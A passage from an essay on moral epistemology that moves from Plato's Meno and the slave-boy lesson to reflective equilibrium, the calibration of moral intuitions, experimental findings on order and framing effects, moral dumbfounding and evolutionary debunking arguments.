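| The diagonal of the original square | 8 square feet | Correct |

The slave first says that the sides must obviously be twice as long. Socrates draws the larger square, and the slave sees that it contains four of the original ones. The slave then tries sides of 3 feet, finds that they give an area of nine square feet, and admits that he doesn't know the answer. Socrates tells Meno that this is progress, because someone who still thought he knew would have no reason to keep looking.

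Socrates returns to the 4-foot by 4-foot square, which is made of four smaller squares, and draws a diagonal across each small square so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts its small square in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of 2 square feet each, or 8 square feet in total.

McGill University's *Plato's Meno* points out that this is a special case of Pythagoras' theorem. The diagonal is √8 feet long, or about 2.83 feet. Since √8 can't be written as a fraction, the slave could have guessed fractions forever without finding the exact answer. Socrates tells him he may point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length.

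The first half of the lesson is an elenchus. The slave believes that doubling a square's sides doubles its area, but this conflicts with what he sees when he counts the smaller squares inside it. He has no difficulty choosing between the two beliefs, because he or Meno can count the squares again and confirm that there are not eight.

### Recollection and Fine's alternative

Socrates explains the slave's success with a doctrine he says he heard from priests, priestesses and poets. The soul is immortal, has been born many times and has learned everything. What people call learning is the recollection of knowledge the soul already has. All of nature is connected, so someone who recollects one thing can go on to discover the rest. Socrates says that virtue is among the things the soul once knew.

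Plato's theory of recollection is an answer to the question of how we can recognise what we are searching for. Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, explains that on this view we can recognise it because we once knew it, and the search has a point because we have forgotten it. Similarly, someone trying to remember a name may be unable to produce it, but can reject wrong suggestions and recognise the right one as soon as somebody says it.

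But people also misremember names with complete confidence. The slave was sure that the sides should be doubled until he saw the drawing, so a feeling of recognition cannot be how he knew that the diagonal was right. Haslanger also asks how the soul acquired its knowledge in the first place. If it did so by inquiry, Meno can ask the same question about the earlier life, so Plato would have to say that the soul always had the knowledge or got it in some other way. Haslanger suggests that the slave may instead have acquired his belief during the lesson, by reasoning about what he already believed. Socrates later says that he would not insist on most of his account, only that people will be better and braver if they believe that they ought to inquire.

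Gail Fine, a historian of ancient philosophy, thinks Plato has a simpler answer to Meno's questions. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the questions are serious only for someone whose mind is a complete blank on the subject. People who lack knowledge can still have true beliefs, and these are enough for inquiry. The slave did not know how to double a square, but he correctly believed that a square has four equal sides. In Fine's reading, Plato adds recollection to explain why such inquiries succeed.

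The reviewer finds it odd that such a famous puzzle should have such an easy solution, especially since Meno seems to have distinguished knowledge from true belief before he met Socrates. Ebrey objects that both men already had some ideas about virtue. Meno had many beliefs about it, and when Socrates said that he did not know "at all" what virtue was, he meant that he could not define it.

Fine's answer explains how people can begin an inquiry, but it explains less well how they recognise that they have finished. The slave had a true belief about the sides of squares and a false one about doubling them, and until he counted, he had no reason to trust one more than the other. True beliefs help someone check an answer only if she relies on them and not on her false ones.

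### From true belief to knowledge

At the end of the lesson the slave has the right answer, but Plato has Socrates say that the slave's new opinions are "like a dream". He will have knowledge only after people have asked him the same questions many times and in different ways.

The slave has agreed that the tilted figure has four equal sides, but so does a squashed diamond, and Socrates never asks him to confirm that the figure's corners are right angles. (They are, because two half right angles meet at each corner.) If someone raised this the next day, the slave might give up a true belief because he could not defend it. He might also not know how to halve a square instead of doubling it. He has yet to acquire abilities much like those that Hills requires for moral understanding, such as giving the reason unprompted and applying it to a new case.

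Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to the town of Larissa will lead people there just as well as a man who knows the way. But true opinions don't stay, he says. They are like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless somebody tied them down. An opinion is tied down by "an account of the reason why", in the translation used in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*. Socrates calls this tying down recollection, and says it turns true opinions into knowledge.

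With Socrates' help, the slave can check in a few minutes that the diagonal works, but recollection takes longer. He needs many more conversations before he knows the answer in Plato's sense. Similarly, someone might follow a moral argument correctly, accept its conclusion, and give up the belief a week later because of a clever objection.

### Whether the questions gave the answer away

Many readers have complained that Socrates teaches the slave while claiming only to question him. Socrates draws the diagonals, and many of the slave's replies amount to "yes". The slave probably wouldn't have thought of the diagonal by himself.

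Mayo-Wilson replies that Socrates taught the slave the construction but left him to recognise which areas were equal and which were larger. Haslanger adds that the slave never relied on Socrates' authority, and that two people who both lacked the answer could have had much the same conversation. These are good replies to the claim that the slave learned nothing for himself, but even if both are right, he checked a construction that Socrates had found rather than discovering the answer himself.

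It is unclear how well the slave checked the construction. He says at one point that he doesn't understand, which suggests that he doesn't simply agree to everything. But Socrates never offers him a plausible wrong construction to see if he will reject it, so it is hard to tell whether he follows the argument or is being polite. The slave is also a character in a dialogue, so his answers are not evidence of how anyone learns. Readers can get better evidence by drawing the figure and counting for themselves.

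### From squares to virtue

Socrates moves from geometry to virtue with very little argument. Mayo-Wilson suggests that the two are comparable because observation cannot settle either kind of question. Seeing other students cheat does not confirm that cheating is right, and if twenty mathematicians added 7 and 5 and got 13, we would not conclude that they were correct. Perhaps people learn both kinds of truth in the same way.

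The slave could check his answer by counting square feet, but Meno has to test his definition of virtue against his own moral judgment. When he defines virtue as the ability to rule over people, Socrates asks whether he should add "justly and not unjustly", and Meno agrees, because he judges that ruling unjustly is not virtue. Callicles would have rejected that judgment and kept the definition, since he holds that by nature it is right for the stronger to rule the weaker and take what they have. Whether the definition fails therefore depends on the moral judgments of the person Socrates is talking to, whereas anyone who counts will find that a 4-foot square has an area of 16 square feet.

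A defender of the comparison could reply that some moral verdicts are almost as secure as the result of counting. Even Polus agrees that Archelaus acted unjustly when he threw a child down a well. Such agreement gives people who disagree about ethics a starting point, but Polus and Socrates still disagree about whether Archelaus is better off for what he did. The verdict is also not knowledge by Socrates' own standards, because he holds that nobody can know what justice is before knowing what virtue is.

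The slave can also measure how wrong he is. His guess of 4 feet gives an area that is 8 square feet too large, and his guess of 3 feet gives one that is 1 square foot too large. The original side of 2 feet is too short, so the answer must lie between 2 and 3. He could try 2.8 feet, which gives 7.84, then 2.9 feet, which gives 8.41, and get as close as he liked without ever thinking of the diagonal. But when Socrates refutes a definition of virtue, Meno learns that it is wrong but not how wrong, and his next attempt may be no closer.

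Later in the *Meno*, Socrates tries to test a claim about virtue against ordinary facts. He and Meno agree that if virtue is knowledge, people can teach it, and that if people can teach it, it must have teachers. They find none. Even the statesman Themistocles could not make others as good as himself. They conclude that virtue is not knowledge, and that good statesmen must rely on true opinions they cannot explain.

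Anyone can check whether virtue has teachers, so this test is closer to counting squares than to consulting an intuition. The weak point is the premise that anything teachable already has teachers. Calculus had none in Plato's Athens, but people have taught it for more than three hundred years. Socrates also leaves the matter open, telling Meno at the end that they will not know for certain how people come to have virtue until they have asked what virtue is, which Meno could not answer at the start.

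## Checking a moral view by reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to one another until they fit, and neither kind of belief automatically takes priority. The method therefore permits more than one response to a conflict. When Meno saw that his definition of virtue allowed for unjust rule, he changed the definition, but Callicles would have kept it and changed his mind about injustice.

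*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked how to justify the rules of logic. He answered that people should amend a rule if it leads to inferences they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy today.

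Rawls started from considered judgements, which are those people make with confidence when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

### Five judgements about lying

Suppose somebody proposes a principle to a woman who has never had a general view about lying. A lie is wrong if the person who hears it would object on learning the reason for it, and otherwise it is permissible. She tests the principle on five of her considered judgements:

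| Her judgement | Would the hearer object? | The principle implies |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to tell a buyer that a car's worn-out brakes are sound. | Yes | Wrong |
| It is fine to tell a friend you are busy on her birthday, to hide a surprise party. | No | Permissible |
| It is fine to tell a murderer that his intended victim has left town. | Yes | Wrong |
| It is wrong for a doctor to tell a dying patient that his tests were clear, to spare him distress. | Yes | Wrong |
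| It is fine to tell a colleague that you enjoyed his dull talk. | Yes, he hates people humouring him | Wrong |

The principle conflicts with her third and fifth judgements. She is certain about the murderer, so she changes the principle's first clause. A lie is now wrong if the hearer would object to it, and not only because it stopped him from wronging somebody. The murderer has no other reason to object, and the new clause doesn't affect the other four cases.

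She is less sure about the colleague. She imagines learning that people had praised her own talks out of pity, finds she would resent it, and decides the compliment was wrong after all. The principle now fits all five of her judgements.

Other revisions were possible. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer, so he would have kept the original clause and given up the third judgement. The woman herself could have kept her view of the compliment and added an exception for trivial lies.

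### Narrow and wide equilibrium

The woman has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles match her initial judgements after minor corrections. Rawls wanted people to go further and reach a wide equilibrium, in which they have also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories, including those from psychology and economics. Ideally, a person would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, but Rawls doubted that anyone could. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium.

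Daniels added that background theories should have some support of their own. The woman might explain her principle by a theory that lies are wrong because they take decisions away from people. This theory gives the principle extra support if she came to believe it by thinking about medical consent, but if she believes it only because of her five judgements about lying, she is counting the same evidence twice.

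### A better fit and the best fit

Someone checking a proposal in this way could be asking whether it makes her views fit together better, in which case she only has to compare her views before and after the change. If she is asking instead whether the result is the best fit available, she has to compare it with the results of every other way of revising her views.

An alternative principle is that a lie is wrong if it does more harm than good, and otherwise permissible. This fits four of the woman's original judgements, but not the one about the dying patient, assuming that he has no affairs to settle and that the lie makes his last days happier. If she gave up that judgement, she would have a simpler principle that also fitted all the others. She might still prefer her own principle, because she is much surer about the patient than she ever was about the compliment. But she has to weigh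 that confidence against simplicity to find out, and there may be better principles that nobody has thought of.

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt turned the search for the best fit into a mathematical problem. In their model, a person accepts or rejects each of a set of claims. Some pairs of claims support each other, and such a pair fits if she accepts both or rejects both. Other pairs conflict, and fit if she accepts one and rejects the other. Each pair has a weight, and the coherence of her views is the total weight of the pairs that fit.

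For example, suppose that someone accepts these four claims:

- **P.** The suffering of birds hardly matters.
- **M.** It is fine to keep hens in cages too small to turn round in.
- **K.** It is wrong to torment a pigeon for fun.
- **L.** It is wrong to keep a dog in a cage too small to turn round in.

P and M support each other, with a weight of 3. P conflicts with K, and M conflicts with L, each with a weight of 2. She accepts all four, so only the first pair fits and her score is 3. Suppose she is certain of K and L. If she rejects only P or only M, she gains 2 but loses 3. If she rejects both, all three pairs fit and her score is 7.

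If she considers one change at a time, she will stay at 3. If a friend suggests that she give up P and M together, she can quickly confirm that this is an improvement, even if she would never have found it herself.

She can also tell that no other revision beats 7, because every pair already fits. In a larger set of claims, some pairs usually won't fit, and then it is much harder to tell whether she has found the best fit. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to accept or reject 100 claims, which is more than 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method finds the best fit for every set of claims.

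Their proof relies on MAX CUT, a problem computer scientists already knew to be hard. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If the points are claims and the links are conflicts, the best division is also the most coherent set of views. A fast method for finding the most coherent views would therefore solve MAX CUT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

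This result is about the hardest cases. Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe faster methods that often do well, including one whose expected score is at least 87.8% of the best possible. A high score gives limited reassurance in ethics, because two sets of views can have similar scores and still disagree about whether it is wrong to cage hens.

Checking whether a change is an improvement can also take some work. The checker may not notice every belief the change affects, and she has to judge how much weight each pair deserves. The model also leaves out conflicts that involve more than two claims, such as the one among the four beliefs in Singer's argument. But the checker still compares only two sets of views, whereas the search for the best fit covers every possible set.

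### Where the process ends

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of the process itself. A simulated agent has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores them from 0 to 1 on three measures:

- **Account (A)** is higher when the theory's implications match the commitments more closely.
- **Systematicity (S)** is higher when the theory has fewer principles and more implications.
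- **Faithfulness (F)** is higher when more of the agent's initial commitments survive.

The overall score in their main examples is 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.1F. The agent chooses the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

Their examples use seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. One agent starts committed to 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is inconsistent because 2 rules out 4. It first adopts sentence 1 as its whole theory, which gives a score of about 0.982. It then rejects 2 and accepts everything sentence 1 implies, which raises the score to 0.998. If it had kept 2 and made the other changes, the score would have been 0.993.

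Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and that the process always ends. In 500 runs with random initial commitments, the agent finished with the best possible score 95% of the time. In another 500 runs with random weights for the three measures, it did so 88% of the time. When the initial commitments favoured two theories equally, there were two best results, and the agent reached one of them at random.

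These success rates are high, but the agent searches far more thoroughly than a person would. Each time it revises its commitments, it considers every combination of accepting, rejecting or taking no view on each sentence, which means 2,187 combinations for seven sentences and more than 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. It still sometimes missed the best score, because improving further would have required changing its theory and commitments together, and it changed only one at a time.

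In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested this model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. All four were good at removing inconsistencies, but their performance otherwise depended heavily on the set-up. The theory and the commitments matched exactly in only a fairly small share of the final states.

### Coherent mistakes

People's views can fit together perfectly and still be false. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, if someone rejects everything she used to accept and accepts everything she used to reject, every pair of claims that fitted before still fits, so her coherence score stays the same. She therefore can't use coherence alone to choose between the two opposite sets of views.

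Thagard and Verbeurgt's solution is to favour some claims from the start, such as reports of observations in science, though even these can be rejected if they fit badly with the rest. They concede that the problem is more serious in ethics. The obvious moral claims to favour are considered judgements, but Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given any reason to think that people's initial confidence in their moral beliefs matches how credible those beliefs are.

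Singer thinks some of these judgements are suspect. Many people think it is worse to save five people by pushing someone off a footbridge than by diverting a trolley onto one person. He suggests that people evolved to react strongly to violence at close range, which was already possible a million years ago, and he thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been possible.

Defenders reply that people seeking a wide equilibrium should consider Singer's theory, and can discount their judgement about the footbridge if the theory convinces them. Singer complains that a method which can absorb any criticism in this way is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but replies that the method still rules out certifying or dismissing a whole class of judgements in advance.

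Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, but it doesn't answer Brandt's objection. A person who asks whether to trust her reaction to the footbridge case must rely on her other judgements, and those may need calibrating too.

### Unreasonable starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath develop the objection in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). Someone might judge, calmly and with complete confidence, that killing people at random is morally required. That judgement could meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. If they then adjusted their other beliefs to fit it, they could reach equilibrium and still be unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people need reasonable starting points as well as a good process.

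A single bad judgement may not survive the process. In the example with seven sentences, the agent gave up sentence 2 because it fitted badly with the others. A set of bad judgements that support each other is more dangerous. In the model, an agent whose commitments exactly match the implications of a single principle already has the maximum score of 1, so it will keep all its commitments, however terrible the principle is.

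One reply is that screening out unreasonable judgements in advance relies on moral and epistemic standards, which people should also assess as part of the process. Carl Knight compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad conclusions don't discredit the scientific method. In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that critics focus too much on where people start and overlook the method's holistic and social sides.

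Talking to other people would probably change the mind of almost anyone who believed such a thing. But other people can influence the killer only if he already gives some weight to their views or has other beliefs they can appeal to. The comparison with science is also imperfect, because a creationist's colleagues can at least show him fossils. The replies give good reasons not to screen judgements in advance, but they don't show that everyone who reaches equilibrium has reasonable views.

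### Two careful checkers

Reasonable people may also reach different equilibria. Rawls accepted that this could happen, and that even one person might reach different ones depending on how her reflection went. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

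A hospice nurse might check the same principle about lying. He shares four of the woman's original judgements, but he thinks the doctor was right to lie to the dying patient. The principle about harm already fits all five of his judgements. If he adopted the woman's revised principle instead, he would have to change his mind about both the patient and the compliment. The revised principle therefore makes her views fit together better and his fit together worse, although neither has made a mistake in checking it.

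Scanlon recommends that people in this position look for where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. The nurse might describe patients he has cared for, and the woman might explain why she would want to know the truth. If neither changes their mind, Scanlon accepts that both views could be equally justified. That may be true, but if there is a fact about whether the doctor acted wrongly, one of them is mistaken.

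This matters more to someone who wants to know whether a proposal is true than to someone who wants to describe a person's moral outlook. Rawls wrote in 1974 that reflective equilibrium is "a kind of psychology" and doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. On that understanding, the woman and the nurse have only learned that their outlooks differ.

Some philosophers consult the public to make the results of reflective equilibrium less dependent on one person's judgements. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit revised their theory of disadvantage after interviewing disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them. Interviews can reveal considerations that a philosopher would have missed, but the philosopher still has to decide which of the interviewees' judgements to accept.

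The nurse can't simply rely on the woman's result, however careful she was, because it depends partly on judgements he doesn't share. But he can test her list of cases and her revised clause against his own judgements in a few minutes.

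## When a check depends on intuitions that cannot be tested independently

When the nurse tests a principle against his own judgements, he gains no reason to think those judgements are true. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1998) suggested that reflective equilibrium gets whatever authority it has from its resemblance to science, where researchers also adjust theories to observations and dismiss some observations as noise. But scientists can test the instruments that supply their observations.

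Cummins's example is Galileo's telescope, which showed mountains on the moon. Galileo's opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope itself had produced them. Paul Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, quotes Cummins's answer, which was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance and see what it distorted. Scientists call this calibration. If a moral intuition is a kind of instrument, the same demand leads to an argument against relying on it:

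1. To check a moral premise, people have to consult a moral intuition.
2. People should trust an instrument only if somebody has tested it against something else.
3. There is nothing else to test moral intuitions against.
4. So people should not trust the intuitions they use to check moral premises.

Cummins argued that no test was available, because it would need a set of correct answers that did not come from intuition. Experts' intuitions won't do, because nobody has calibrated those either, and there is no point in testing people on cases where everyone already agrees. A complete and well-supported theory could supply the answers, but it would also answer every other question, so Cummins concluded that philosophical intuitions can be calibrated only when nobody needs them.

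### Perception and memory

Michael Huemer, who defends moral intuition in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), objects that the same demand applies to perception and memory. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at something, or that memory is reliable without remembering how often it was right. If we may trust only what we have tested independently, we can trust almost nothing.

Irikefe similarly argues that people knew the size and shape of the objects they pointed the telescope at only because they had seen and measured them, using senses that nobody had calibrated. An eye test likewise relies on the eyesight of the person who gives it. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that Galileo's tests were incomplete. Galileo had tried the telescope on towers and other objects on earth but could not try it on a lunar landscape he already knew, and opponents such as Martin Horky exploited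 this.

These replies show that a chain of tests has to start with something untested. But the senses have advantages that moral intuitions may lack. Brian Weatherson points out that people can use one sense to check another. A stick half in water looks bent but feels straight. Irikefe replies, correctly, that touch needs calibrating too. But if two senses could easily have disagreed and don't, their agreement is some evidence for both. The nearest equivalent in ethics may be comparing intuitions about cases with intuitions about principles, though both could come from the same upbringing.

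Perception also gets feedback from the world. Avner Baz remarks that people who misperceive things may bump their heads on them, whereas a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary case will at worst conflict with the philosophical consensus. Irikefe answers by citing a survey that asked almost 700 American adults which of two photographs of presidential inaugurations showed the larger crowd. Among Donald Trump's voters, 15% chose the half-empty photograph of his inauguration, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. This shows that people can ignore what is in front of them, or answer as if they did, but anyone who doubts the answer can still count the people in the photographs.

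### Working outwards from easy cases

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a less demanding kind of calibration. It requires some cases with known answers and a theory of how the instrument works that explains why it should also succeed in other cases. Galileo might have been able to calibrate his telescope this way, with towers as the known cases and a good theory of lenses. Weinberg and colleagues did not think philosophers could yet do this for intuitions. The abstract of *Intuition & Calibration* also offers no good option at present but leaves open the possibility of a future one.

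Irikefe is more hopeful because he thinks people are generally reliable when they judge in everyday life that an act was kind or cruel, and that they use the same abilities to judge philosophers' cases. He expects them to remain reliable when a case is mundane, meaning that it could easily happen in the world as it is. Winning the lottery is mundane in this sense, although it is very rare. Singer's case of a child drowning in a pond is clearly mundane. Irikefe treats mundaneness as a rule of thumb that experimental results can override.

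His best experimental evidence is about knowledge. In one study, people in 23 countries judged whether a character who is right by luck knows something, and between about 70% and 90% gave the answer most philosophers give. Such agreement makes it unlikely that a verdict is merely a local custom, but everyone could still be making the same mistake. Calibrating moral intuitions on everyday cases also assumes that everyday moral judgements are mostly right, which is part of what the sceptic doubts.

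Some tests don't require knowing the right answer. If a bathroom scale shows a different weight each time its owner steps on it, she can tell that something is wrong without knowing what she weighs, though she wouldn't detect an error this way if the scale always showed three kilos too many. Researchers can test intuitions in the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the verdict changes.

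### Order effects among philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which professional philosophers and two other groups read moral cases. The cases included trolley problems, pairs that contrast doing harm with allowing it, and pairs in which the same conduct turns out well or badly by luck. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree.

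Perhaps the philosophers had answered carelessly, or knew little about these particular cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested these explanations on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two of the following cases in random order, one of which was always Switch:

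- **Switch.** Someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto one.
- **Push.** Someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path to save the five.
- **Drop.** Someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path to save the five.

They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| | Switch read first | Switch read second |
|---|---|---|
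| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |

A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so the order moved the average verdict on Switch from slightly good to slightly bad. The effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. They look even larger for specialists in ethics, but this comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference could be due to chance.

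Half the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had stable opinions about them.

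The wording of a choice also had a large effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people unless somebody acted, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise would save nobody. In the first such case they read, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, compared with 32% when it gave the number who would be saved.

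Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five, framing influenced both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. By a strict criterion, philosophers were affected only by a choice like the one about the disease. Laypeople were also affected by whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers this would save or the fisherman it would kill. Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that the philosophers' advantage on the shark case would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. He and Horvath think philosophers may resist some distortions, but that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone.

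These results give us reason to distrust some moral intuitions more than others. Reading Push second lowered its average rating only from 5.5 to 5.2, so a checker can rely more safely on a verdict about Push than on one about Switch. General principles may be steadier too, although in 2012 the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. That year, 62% endorsed it after reading Switch first, compared with 46% after reading Push first. But in 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

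Perceptual judgements also depend on order. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. But people who notice this can check the water with a thermometer, whereas a philosopher who notices that her verdict on Switch depends on what she read first has learned only that she should be less confident in it.

### Judgements without reasons

A checker who cannot test an intuition directly might still ask what reasons she has for it. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy found that people often keep a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. They told 31 students at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged every objection by pointing out that nobody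 was harmed. At first 20% of the students thought the act was acceptable, and by the end only 32% did. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but that the interviewer had talked them out of stating any. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students rated the claim that the relationship would not suffer at about 25 and the claim that there would be no bad consequences at 20.

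They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. None of the 21 changed their verdict, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason for it. Yet all 21 said they did not believe the act would be free of bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those questioned said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

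In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the story was free of harm and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said the act was not acceptable. In interviews, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one person who was dumbfounded, and they report the rate as 1 in 53. But the other 39 students could not have counted as dumbfounded, so a fairer rate is 1 in 14, or 4 in 14 before the interviews.

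McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that those interviews pressure people to seem consistent. They also argue that someone can endorse a reason a researcher offers without having based their judgement on it. In their own experiments, they excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it themselves, and they still found dumbfounding. According to the abstract, few participants also applied their reasons about harm consistently in other situations.

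Researchers have not settled how common dumbfounding is, but Royzman and colleagues' results raise a different problem with checking a principle against an imaginary case. People may be unable to believe what the case stipulates. When critics of utilitarianism add that nobody will find out what the surgeon did, a reader may still react as if the surgeon gets caught. Her verdict could then be right about real hospitals but give her no evidence about the case as described.

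### Where an intuition comes from

A checker can also ask what caused an intuition. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, learning that natural selection or something else caused our moral beliefs undermines our reasons for holding them in the same way.

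Sharon Street gives the most sweeping version of the argument. She argues that natural selection shaped human values because some values helped people to survive and have children. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, there is no reason to think that knowing them would have helped, so our values would match them only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad point out that nobody worries about having evolved mistaken beliefs about etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what is polite.

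Other debunking arguments have narrower targets. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare. Joshua Greene argues that judgements based on duties and rights are less well justified than judgements based on consequences. Like Singer, he distrusts people's reaction to pushing the man in the footbridge case. Dale and Saad discuss such arguments because developers have to decide which values to give AI systems, and a convincing argument against a developer's own values gives her a reason not to build them in.

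Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings give a rough idea of how much a narrow argument could achieve. The average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. The main difference between Push and Drop is physical contact, which therefore accounts for about half the gap between Push and Switch. Someone who thinks contact is irrelevant can discount that half, but the other half remains, perhaps because Drop uses a person to stop the boxcar. Contact can also affect what people think of a principle that doesn't mention it. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who had read Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike.

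Critics often reply that debunkers need moral premises too. An experiment can show that people react to physical contact, but it can't show that contact doesn't matter morally. Selim Berker made this objection to Greene in 2009, arguing that Greene's conclusion depends entirely on the claim about irrelevance and that the science adds no support. Katia Vavova makes a related point about sweeping arguments like Street's. To show that evolution probably led us away from the moral truth, a debunker needs some idea of what that truth is. If survival and the care of children are good, for example, evolution may have led people roughly toward the truth. But a debunker who sets aside all moral beliefs can't say whether survival and the care of children are good.

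The reply is strongest against arguments that target every moral belief at once. A narrower argument needs only a moral premise that the checker already accepts. As *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* notes, calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself part of a moral theory, but some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. Hardly anyone thinks the order in which a person reads two cases affects what is right in either. People disagree more about whether physical contact matters, so the footbridge argument will convince fewer people.

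### When the insight contradicts the intuition

Suppose a friend tells the nurse that a large enough number of mild headaches would be worse than one person's twenty years of agony. The nurse is certain this is false. If he checks the claim by asking himself whether it seems true, he will reject it whether or not it is true. He therefore needs to check it against something other than the intuition it contradicts.

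His friend can give him an argument:

1. It is worse for ten times as many people to suffer a harm that is very slightly milder.
2. Thirty such steps lead from twenty years of agony to an hour's mild headache.
3. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.
4. So it is worse for 10³⁰ people to have a mild headache for an hour than for one person to suffer twenty years of agony.

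Alastair Norcross defended a conclusion like this in "Comparing Harms" (1997), while Rachels and Temkin have used similar sequences as a reason to give up transitivity.

The nurse can consider each step separately, using his intuitions about harms of nearly equal severity instead of the intuition under attack. Suppose he is 97% sure of each step. If the chances of error are independent, the probability that all thirty steps are right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, it is 97%, and if no two of them could be wrong at once, it is 10%. He could therefore accept each step on its own and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. The steps may also seem right partly because they are so small, as Thomas noted about the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems.

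He can also test whether his intuition responds to numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The nurse is trying to imagine more than a hundred billion billion times as many people as are alive today, which is far from mundane in Irikefe's sense. Even if he thinks the number of headaches makes no difference when the alternative is agony, he presumably agrees that 10³⁰ headaches are far worse than a million. If the larger number doesn't seem worse to him, his reaction is insensitive to numbers even where he thinks they matter, and he should trust it less in the comparison with agony.

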